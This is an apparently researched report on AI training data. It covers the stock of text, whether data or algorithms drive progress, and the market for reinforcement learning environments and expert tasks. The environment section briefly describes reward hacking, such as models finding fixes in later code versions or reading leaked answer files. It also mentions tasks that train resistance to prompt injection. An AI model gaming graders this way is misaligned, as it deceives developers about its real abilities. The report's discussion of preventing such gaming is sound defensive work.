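The high ratios also show that developers have some room to use less text. They use this much because it makes models cheaper to serve, and if text became scarce they could train larger models on fewer tokens each. Huang and colleagues write that high-quality text has replaced compute as the limit on pretraining, but their own count suggests that the total amount of text was not yet a tight constraint for many models, although the best text may have been. A moderate departure from the optimum also wastes little compute. Under the corrected scaling law for dense models, halving the tokens and doubling the parameters is about as bad as losing 16%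 of the compute.

Repeating text could also cover part of the gap. Nesov notes that five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of the 400 trillion. The 2028 run would need about 14 passes over 100 trillion, which he expects to work poorly. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that a repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in training runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten passes with 300 tokens per parameter. If the same holds for sparse models, their high ratios of tokens to parameters would also let them reuse text more often.

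Huang and colleagues likewise found that repeated text stays useful for longer when there is more distinct text per parameter. But both teams used models far smaller than frontier models, and Qin and colleagues found that repetition helps less as models grow. A commenter on Nesov's essay also suggests that very large training sets may already contain the same facts many times in different words, so additional passes would teach the model less.

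### Whether training sets grew as projected

Companies disclose the size of some training sets, and Epoch AI collects the figures. The table gives several, with ratios calculated from the number of tokens and either the compute or the active parameters.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 40 |
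| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 500 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 720 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 2,500 |

Disclosed training sets have grown, but more slowly than projected. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the largest training set would have exceeded 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026 if it had grown 2.5-fold a year, and reached about 70 trillion if it had doubled each year. Qwen3 nearly matched the faster rate in April 2025, with 36 trillion tokens, but none of the later models in the table used more. Qwen3's training set was a little over a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text in the 2024 estimate.

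The slowdown doesn't show that text is running out. Most of the companies that disclose these figures have much less compute than the leaders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with about 10^25 FLOP, for which Nesov's ratio gives only 20 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek already used more text than the ratio requires. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, training compute rose about 2.9-fold and training tokens rose 2.2-fold, a larger increase in tokens than the square-root rule predicts. The *DeepSeek-V4* report describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, about the same as the number used in training, which suggests roughly one pass over the text.

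Text use at the frontier is harder to judge. Epoch AI's table has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth of the size Nesov considered for 2026. If all of its compute had gone into pretraining, the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 141 trillion at 240. Based on the public record, a frontier developer could therefore have used a modest share of the distinct text, or could have used all of it and begun to repeat it.

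Token counts from different companies are also not quite comparable, because they use different tokenizers. The Korean model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with a tokenizer that can merge several common words into one token. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenizers its developers tested. This difference of about 20% is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty in the stock of text.

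### The shortage of Chinese text

The amount of text available varies widely by language. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for nearly half. If those shares hold for the indexed web, keeping the same 20% after filtering would leave about 1.3 trillion tokens of distinct Chinese text and 50 trillion of English. The true figures could be quite different, since published estimates of the English share alone range from about 20% to 59%.

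Much Chinese writing is also unavailable to most developers. The messaging service WeChat and the video platform Douyin do not share their data with outside companies, and some publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and agriculture. Stan describes the plan as treating data as strategic infrastructure.

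The shortage does not limit Chinese developers to small training sets, because their models also train on text in other languages. In DeepSeek's own tests, the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 90.8% on CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and 90.1% on the mainly English MMLU. The exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that general knowledge carries over between languages. Models cannot learn facts recorded only in Chinese from other languages, so the shortage mostly affects coverage of those facts. The government's plan is consistent with this, since it focuses on specialised industrial data that a larger web crawl would not supply.

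### What a count of public text leaves out

The largest omission is private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the closed parts of the web by dividing the amount of text on a platform by its share of web traffic. The method gave 3,000 trillion tokens with Facebook's figures and 140 trillion with Reddit's, so the average of about 760 trillion is very rough. Instant messages might add another 1,000 trillion. Using all of this text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, and full use is unlikely because of privacy law, low quality and the division of the data among rival companies.

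Images and video are harder to convert into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues counted an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, a midpoint between estimates of 3 and several hundred, so the world's photographs amount to a few hundred trillion tokens and its online video to about 1,000 trillion. The video figure may be too low, because the YouTube upload rate they cite implies about 300 trillion tokens over ten years, but they report 100 trillion. It could also be far too high if most of the useful information is in the speech, which supplies at most 4 or 5 tokens a second. Cameras could record vastly more video than now exists, so the important unknown is how much a language model learns from video.

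The count also gives equal value to every token that passes the filter, although good examples of some skills are rare. Companies can pay people to produce such examples, as they already do when they buy reinforcement learning tasks, but Villalobos and colleagues judged that paying people to write enough ordinary text would be uneconomical.

Purchases of printed books show that a token count can be a poor measure of a text's value. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk") reported single orders of 1,000 to a million copies. A million different books of 100,000 words each would contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. These buyers are presumably paying for better writing, or for knowledge that the web lacks.

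## Experiments that separate better data from better algorithms

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder that they call algorithmic progress. In August 2025, Beren Millidge argued that this label is misleading because most of the remainder comes from better data. He proposed treating compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs.

Millidge's main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He thinks a model trained on Llama 2's kind of data would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even if that data were unlimited. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions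 close to what benchmarks test. Nobody measures how well models do on obscure forum posts from 2008, but Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on them.

This comparison was not controlled, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so part of its advantage came from the extra data and the compute needed to train on it. Millidge was also writing from experience in the field, without detailed evidence. He therefore suggested holding compute fixed, training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data, and seeing whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters more. He expected the data to matter more.

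The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A follower can train on the answers that a leading model gives to the public, but it can't copy training tricks that way, so Patel infers that data drives most progress. This inference is uncertain because developers also publish many of their methods, and rapid software progress from any source would let a follower match a leader within months using less compute.

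### How researchers estimate software progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of the remainder. They collected the loss, size and amount of training data of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then added a time trend to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, so that each parameter and each token counts for more in later years:

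effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

effective data = D × e^(h × years)

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates, g and h. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year.

"Effective data" in this model rises whenever a developer needs fewer tokens, whether because the text improved or because the model learned more from each token. The fit therefore cannot separate better data from better algorithms. It also cannot reliably separate g from h. Anson Ho, the study's first author, reports for Epoch AI that most of the gain seemed to come from data efficiency, but that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed it to parameter efficiency instead.

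The estimate also assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. But developers with better methods often have more compute too, so a statistical fit can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Ho cites a calculation by Parker Whitfill in which, because of this error, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

Another approach is to pick a level of capability and track how the training compute needed to reach it changes over time. This needs fewer assumptions, but often only a handful of models match that level, so a single pair can skew the estimate. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that monthly gain to a year gives 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

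Several estimates are nevertheless close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the prices of open models. None of the three measures how much of the gain came from data.

### Recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025

In a 2026 interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Patel announced an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. Patel ran it with Jerry Han, a college student. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of text and one openly published model recipe, which covers the architecture, optimizer and other training settings.

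The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger crawl, filtered with a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer and the same maximum passage length. To reduce noise, they trained at least three models with different random starting values for each point on their scaling curves.

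They could not rank the results by loss, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data, so they used a standard set of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, described in *OLMES* (2024). Small models often cannot handle the usual format of picking a lettered option. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the standard also scores each answer separately as a continuation of the question, and counts the better of the two results.

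To turn scores into a compute multiplier, a researcher plots score against training compute for an old corpus and a new one, with the recipe unchanged. The old corpus reaches some score at 10^19 FLOP. The researcher then finds the smallest amount of compute at which the new corpus reaches the same score:

compute multiplier = compute needed with the old corpus / compute needed with the new corpus

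If training on the new corpus takes only 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP, the multiplier is 12. The same method works for recipes when the corpus stays fixed.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The equivalent annual gains are 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes. Because these gains multiply, it is fairer to compare them in doublings, and by this measure data contributed almost twice as much as recipes (about 3.6 doublings against 1.9).

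Patel and Han also trained one model for each of the 49 pairs of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed amount to the score explained 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% includes random noise and any interaction between recipe and data. Improving either the recipe or the corpus therefore seems to help with most choices of the other.

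The joint gain is smaller than the product of the two compute multipliers. Multiplying 12.0 for data by 3.7 for recipes gives 44, but moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold (3.9 doublings) over six years. Crediting data with its full 12-fold gain leaves 0.3 of a doubling for recipes, while crediting recipes with their full 3.7-fold gain leaves 2.0 doublings for data. Measured in doublings, data therefore supplied between about half and nine-tenths of the joint gain, depending on which is counted first.

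Newer datasets and recipes did not always score higher than older ones. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that patents and code do little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. One newer recipe also scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on a corpus of educational web pages.

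### Algorithms whose value grows with scale

The joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is well below the threefold estimate from Ho and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from algorithms that help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing modern transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory.

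They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and most had little effect. A newer activation function, which sets how strongly each unit in the network responds, saved about 15% of the compute, and the choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%. Multiplying the separate effects of four later improvements predicted a 3.43-fold combined gain, but a transformer that lacked all four was only 1.33 times less efficient. The gains overlapped, as they did in Patel and Han's experiment.

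Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute between these two points.

They extrapolated the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for the 2025 frontier, and added estimates from other papers. The total gain over an LSTM was about 21,400-fold. Two changes account for 91% of it on a logarithmic scale. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed 846-fold, and correcting an earlier rule that put too much compute into parameters and too little into data contributed nearly tenfold. The second gain requires more text, so a developer without enough text could not get all of it.

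For the period 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' trend implies about 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 3 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data selection, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain it. This factor does not measure what data contributed, because they ran no experiments on datasets and measured efficiency by loss, which cannot fully capture the benefit of a corpus that makes a model better at useful tasks.

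Scale dependence also means that measured progress can continue when nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with steadily more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute, but it shows no improvement over the previous year's transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend will overestimate what software can achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

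*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why this is a problem for forecasting models. The paper contrasts the usual effective-compute model with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a developer who stopped adding compute would eventually gain nothing from further algorithmic discoveries.

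Released models show a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides changes in benchmark scores among scaling, progress shared across the industry, company-specific methods and features specific to individual models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, scaling accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Among successively smaller models with nearly constant performance, shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally. This analysis does not settle Millidge's claim, because a company-specific advantage could come from private data as easily as from private algorithms.

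### How the results fit together

The annual estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Evidence | Gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of published models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Statistical model of released models, 2025 (listed by Epoch AI) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Falling compute at fixed capability, 2025 (listed by Epoch AI) | 20× | 2× to 200× |
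| Architecture experiments, extrapolated (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.2× | None given |
| Recipes and corpora, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

The first two ranges are 95% intervals, the third is an 80% interval around an overall judgment, and the last covers one standard deviation. Patel and Han's narrow range reflects variation between their runs but not uncertainty from their choice of recipes, corpora and benchmarks. They expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger because they could tune only a few training settings.

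The two experiments conflict less than they seem. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it excludes the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also chose the best model size for every combination, which removed the second-largest gain, the better split between parameters and data. Their result concerns the later refinements, whose gains Gundlach and colleagues also found to be modest. Data could therefore be the larger source of gains since 2019, even if the transformer was the larger source in the decade before.

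Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. His best guess is that software progress is tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. He doubts that changes to the algorithms alone could account for that gain. Better data could explain much of it, especially text from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of training a small model to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Some of this apparent saving arises because analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

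Ho also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain this, because their benefits appear when compute grows. He therefore considers better data the more likely cause, though he does not think either explanation fully fits the numbers. He adds that better data might help large runs more than small ones, in which case the two explanations would overlap.

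### Small models, easy tests and one web crawl

The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used about a millionth of the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. Many changes to model recipes since 2019 were meant to keep very large runs stable or reduce the compute needed to process long passages, and they show little benefit at the experiment's small scale. OLMo 2, for example, includes adjustments that stop internal values from growing out of control. Patel and Han argue that such work mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. If they are right, their multiplier of 3.7 greatly understates how much recipes matter at the frontier.

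The value of better data may also change with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A frontier developer that filtered the web as strictly might have to train on the remaining text dozens of times, and could do better with a larger, less filtered corpus.

There is some evidence that the data effect holds in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP that reported a tenfold efficiency gain for its best new corpus. Most of the common web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another. The tenfold gain is close to Patel and Han's factor of 12, and the study used up to a thousand times their largest compute budget, though still far less than frontier runs use.

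Quantity could also matter more as runs grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. The 2019 corpus was therefore large enough for the experiment, and the 12-fold gain came almost entirely from better selection. At about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, a compute-optimal run would need all 9 billion tokens in the older corpus. Larger runs would have to repeat them, which would put that corpus at a further disadvantage. A larger experiment could therefore show a bigger advantage for modern data even if filtering mattered less.

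The choice of test probably favoured data. The ten OLMES benchmarks are relatively easy and mostly test knowledge and everyday reasoning, and developers of recent corpora have deliberately selected pages that improve performance on such tests. The Pile's poor result shows how much the outcome can depend on the match between corpus and test. A coding benchmark might rank the same corpora quite differently. Gundlach and colleagues' use of loss has the opposite effect, because it largely leaves out the benefits of better data.

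Most of the newer corpora in the experiment are different selections of pages from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain measures the value of choosing better pages from a nearly fixed supply. It does not measure the gain from synthetic data, examples written by experts or text missing from the crawl. A developer also cannot improve a finite collection indefinitely by discarding its worst parts.

Companies may have progressed beyond these open recipes and corpora. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research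 and compute. It gives no separate figure for data, and training on more or better code would also reduce this loss.

### Gains after pretraining

Neither experiment covers post-training, which has produced many of the largest recent gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the pretraining compute.

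Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as an improvement in either data or algorithms. Its training methods are algorithms, but they work only with suitable tasks and graders, which count as data. Millidge adds that it began to work well partly because better pretraining data had produced models that could already solve some of the tasks, and so earn rewards to learn from. Crediting the whole improvement to the algorithm would miss the contribution of the pretraining data.

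Greenblatt outlined a comparison that could separate some of these effects. One team would build a post-training pipeline with the best current methods, internet data and very little work from human experts. Another would use the weaker methods of 2024 and a great deal of expert work. He expects the first pipeline to do quite well, which would mean that knowing how to make good training tasks matters more than buying more expert labour. Patel gives much more weight to the expert data that companies have bought.

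### Whether data selection is a form of research

Greenblatt also disputes what gains from data imply about bottlenecks. He says the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered web corpus, is "better described as an algorithmic improvement". Developers built better scrapers, tried different filters, trained models on the results and kept what worked, rather than paying experts to write new text. An AI system could do the same work if it had enough compute for the trials.

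On this view, better data may have caused most of the remainder, as Millidge claims, but the bottleneck would have been researchers' time and experiment compute rather than data collection. Patel and Han accept that their results are compatible with data improving much faster once AI systems can run this research themselves.

The argument applies less well to coverage gaps. A filter can find good explanations of chemistry among billions of web pages, but it cannot recover a laboratory procedure that nobody put online. A developer would have to record that procedure, have an expert demonstrate it, or build a task in which a model could discover it. The recipe-and-corpus experiment does not estimate the value of such additions, because all its corpora consist of already published text.

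## Collecting data for reinforcement learning and expert work

A growing industry sells developers the expert examples and practice tasks that published text lacks. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that sell reinforcement learning environments. Older suppliers such as Mercor and Surge AI, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell environments.

### Demonstrations, rubrics and environments

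The simplest product is a demonstration, in which an expert carries out a task or confirms that a model has done it correctly. The developer then trains the model to imitate a record of the work. One good record is enough to train on, whereas reinforcement learning needs many attempts of varying quality and a grader that can tell the better ones from the worse. Developers therefore use demonstrations where good examples are easy to make but reliable graders are not. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the frontier rely more on demonstrations because reinforcement learning is hard to run at large scale.

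For work that no program can check, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model then scores each attempt against the rubric. A rubric for a legal memo might give points for citing the right statute and for noticing that a deadline has passed. The expert writes the rubric once, and the model can apply it to thousands of attempts.

The hard part is getting the grader to agree with experts, including on unusual cases. Invisible Technologies, a supplier, says this takes a long series of revisions, in which the first grader is wrong and the tenth is better. A poor grader also wastes compute, because the model needs more attempts to learn from noisy scores.

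Environments imitate the software people use at work. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Mercor's chief executive in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Developers also save successful attempts from environments and use them as demonstrations for later models.

### One environment from design to scoring

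Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which finance professionals use to look up company and market data. In one task, the model might have to find the five-year compound annual growth rate of several companies' revenue.

Engineers first build a replica of the website or product, with realistic data and a working interface. SemiAnalysis estimates that a simple website replica costs about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Cheap replicas can be useless, and a researcher at one lab complained that many suppliers have a model write a buggy website that is no use for training.

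Someone who knows finance then writes the tasks, and one such environment can support hundreds of them. The writer has to know what analysts actually ask for and roughly where current models fail. Heavy users of the models may be better than AI researchers at judging where the models fail. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a complex software engineering task occasionally costs $20,000.

The grader in this example can be a short program that applies a formula:

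growth rate = (final revenue / initial revenue)^(1/5) − 1

If revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million over five years, the correct answer for compound annual growth is 10%. The task writer still has to decide how much rounding to allow and how to handle a company with a missing year. Preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work, is harder. On coding tasks, models have found the fix by looking at later versions of the same project. A careless copy of the terminal might leave the reference answers in a file that the model can open. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of testing.

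Next, the developer checks the difficulty by having a model attempt each task many times. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These tests are noisy, since a task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no successes in 64 attempts and an 8% chance in 128. If the model never succeeds, a second expert can try the task without seeing the answer, to find out whether it is possible.

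Once the model passes a task around 70% of the time in training, the developer may retire it and move on to harder ones. Text such as an encyclopaedia page can be reused to train the next model, but a task that the last model mastered will add little to that training.

### Which people are scarce

The engineering is the easiest part of building an environment to automate. The blog post *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) cites AutoEnv, which uses coding agents to write environments for about $4 each, about 1/5,000 of the price of a website replica. That price covers writing the code, but most of the difficulty lies in designing realistic tasks and checking the graders. Environments at this price would end any shortage only if they were as useful as the replicas.

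Suppliers disagree about whether experts are hard to find. Peter McIntyre heads Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier developers. Some of its tasks train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Designing these tasks takes experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also said that companies will "just produce slop" if they try to expand too fast.

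The founders and researchers who spoke to Barber and Denain worried more about supervision. Contractors need motivation and may secretly use a language model to do their work, so a supplier needs people who can recognise good tasks and reject bad ones. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to produce more tasks at the required quality.

Foody, by contrast, writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, but the size of the network is a poor measure of how much work they can do. Outlook Business reports in *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, which is about a dollar a day for each member of the network. If a working expert earned $400 a day, that sum would pay for only about 10,000 people, so most of the five million must work rarely or not at all.

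These accounts are compatible if scarcity varies by field. A supplier can probably find thousands of accountants but only a few people who are very good at breaking AI systems. All three sources also have something to sell. McIntyre's company benefits if buyers think expertise is rare, and Mercor benefits if buyers think it can supply as much expertise as they want.

### What companies spend

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Among its competitors, Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion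 in 2024 and Scale AI had $870 million, Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters.

In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), Will Depue puts the industry's total payments to data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, without a breakdown. The figure excludes data that AI companies make themselves.

The companies mostly keep their data budgets secret, though by September 2025 Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Company accounts give only loose upper limits on data spending. Reuters, in *Anthropic's IPO filings*, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025. The other $5.32 billion covered data, salaries, marketing and everything else. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in the same year, according to TechSpot, and paid $10.59 billion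 of it to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. That leaves $8.59 billion for data, researchers' pay and other suppliers of compute.

*OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* (PC Gamer) mentions an OpenAI forecast of $500 million in data purchases in one year, followed by a decline. The forecast may be old, and data suppliers' growth since 2024 suggests that purchases across the industry have risen instead.

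AI companies spend much more on compute than on data. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, about five times the estimate for a year earlier. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

Developers use some of this compute to generate data. Transformer reports guesses of around 20%. At that share, Anthropic would have spent about $1.2 billion of its $5.93 billion on generating data in six months, twice what Mercor received from all makers of foundation models over the same period. Outside purchases may therefore be the smaller part of what a developer spends on data.

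Training on a purchased task also costs money. Mechanize, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimates the amount by assuming 64 attempts per training run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per run

Over five runs, the task would use $2,400 of compute. Mechanize sells tasks and has an interest in showing that expensive ones are worth buying. It also prices the compute at the kind of rate customers pay for tokens, which is probably well above a developer's own cost. If the developer's cost were a fifth of that rate, the total would be $480.

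The next table compares these figures. It doubles Anthropic's half-year compute to get an annual rate of $11.9 billion.

| Spending on data | Compute for comparison | Data as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's possible environment budget, $1 billion a year | Anthropic's training, research and internal use, $11.9 billion a year | about 8% |
| All outside suppliers, $7 billion a year | Research compute at Anthropic and OpenAI, $30.9 billion a year | under 23%, since other companies also buy data |
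| One task, $200 to $2,000 | Training on that task, $2,400 | 8% to 83% |

A budget of $1 billion would buy five million tasks at $200 each. By Mechanize's estimate, training on all of them would take $12 billion of compute, roughly Anthropic's entire annual rate of compute spending. At $2,000 each, the same budget would buy 500,000 tasks, which would need $1.2 billion of compute. Compute would soon limit a developer that could get good tasks for $200 each.

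### Returns to more tasks

Researchers have measured the value of extra text far more thoroughly than the value of extra training tasks. The Skywork-SWE project (2025), which used a semi-automated pipeline to turn software projects into training tasks, reported a scaling law for software engineering data. If that law has the usual form, each additional gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of tasks, so an automated pipeline would be much more useful than experts writing tasks by hand.

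In OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, the score on a mathematics competition rises from roughly 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases about 10,000-fold across the two models. The charts do not show how many different tasks the models practised on, so the gain could come from more attempts, more tasks or both. An experiment could distinguish these effects by fixing the compute and varying only the number of tasks. If 10,000 tasks with ten attempts each produced a much better model than 1,000 tasks with a hundred attempts each, the variety of tasks would be the limiting factor.

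### How far skills carry over

The number of tasks a developer needs depends heavily on how well skills transfer. If practice on software projects also made a model good at accounting, the developer could skip most accounting tasks.

Industry opinion mostly suggests that skills learned on one kind of task transfer only partly to others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for such tasks might be shrinking. A researcher wanted tasks similar enough to share skills, a preference that would make little sense if training on any task helped equally with every other.

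Depue points to the uneven abilities of current models. He thinks they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if developers had comparable data for those fields. He also attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data collection. Weak transfer between fields could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. Software comes with tests that make grading easy, and a company that collects more data in a field probably also assigns more researchers to it.

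Tom Davidson of Forethought expects transfer to improve. He told Transformer that a model able to learn law, games and drug discovery quickly would probably have acquired a general way of learning, and would then need only a little human data in each new field. His prediction is about future models that learn more efficiently, so it is consistent with weak transfer in today's models.

Foody distinguishes knowing how professionals do a task from knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. However well a model learns, it can get the second kind of knowledge only from the company.

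If transfer is weak, developers might need separate tasks for each of the more than 800 occupations that Foody counts in the United States. At 10,000 tasks per occupation and $1,000 per task, they would need roughly eight million tasks, which would cost $8 billion to buy and $19 billion to train on by Mechanize's estimate. The largest developers could afford that over a few years. But if each task took an expert two days, writing them all would take about 64,000 working years, before any checking. The figure of 10,000 is only an assumption, and better transfer could reduce it greatly.

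### The case for a much larger effort

Depue argues that AI companies are on course to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Reaching $100 billion from $7 billion would require spending to nearly double every year. That would still be less than OpenAI alone plans to spend on compute. Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that the company forecasts spending $665 billion to run and train its models through 2030, or about $130 billion a year over five years.

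Depue regards the internet as a one-time gift to AI developers, because people built it for other reasons and it happened to contain most of the data language models needed. Much of the information models still lack exists only inside companies or in people's heads. More efficient learning would not help with information nobody has recorded, so he expects data collection to determine how fast AI automates the economy.

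He also expects the last pieces of data to be the most valuable. A job may consist of many steps that all have to go right. If a model completes each of 100 steps with 99% reliability, it finishes the whole job 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. A dataset that fixes the remaining errors could then be worth far more than an earlier one that improved each step by more.

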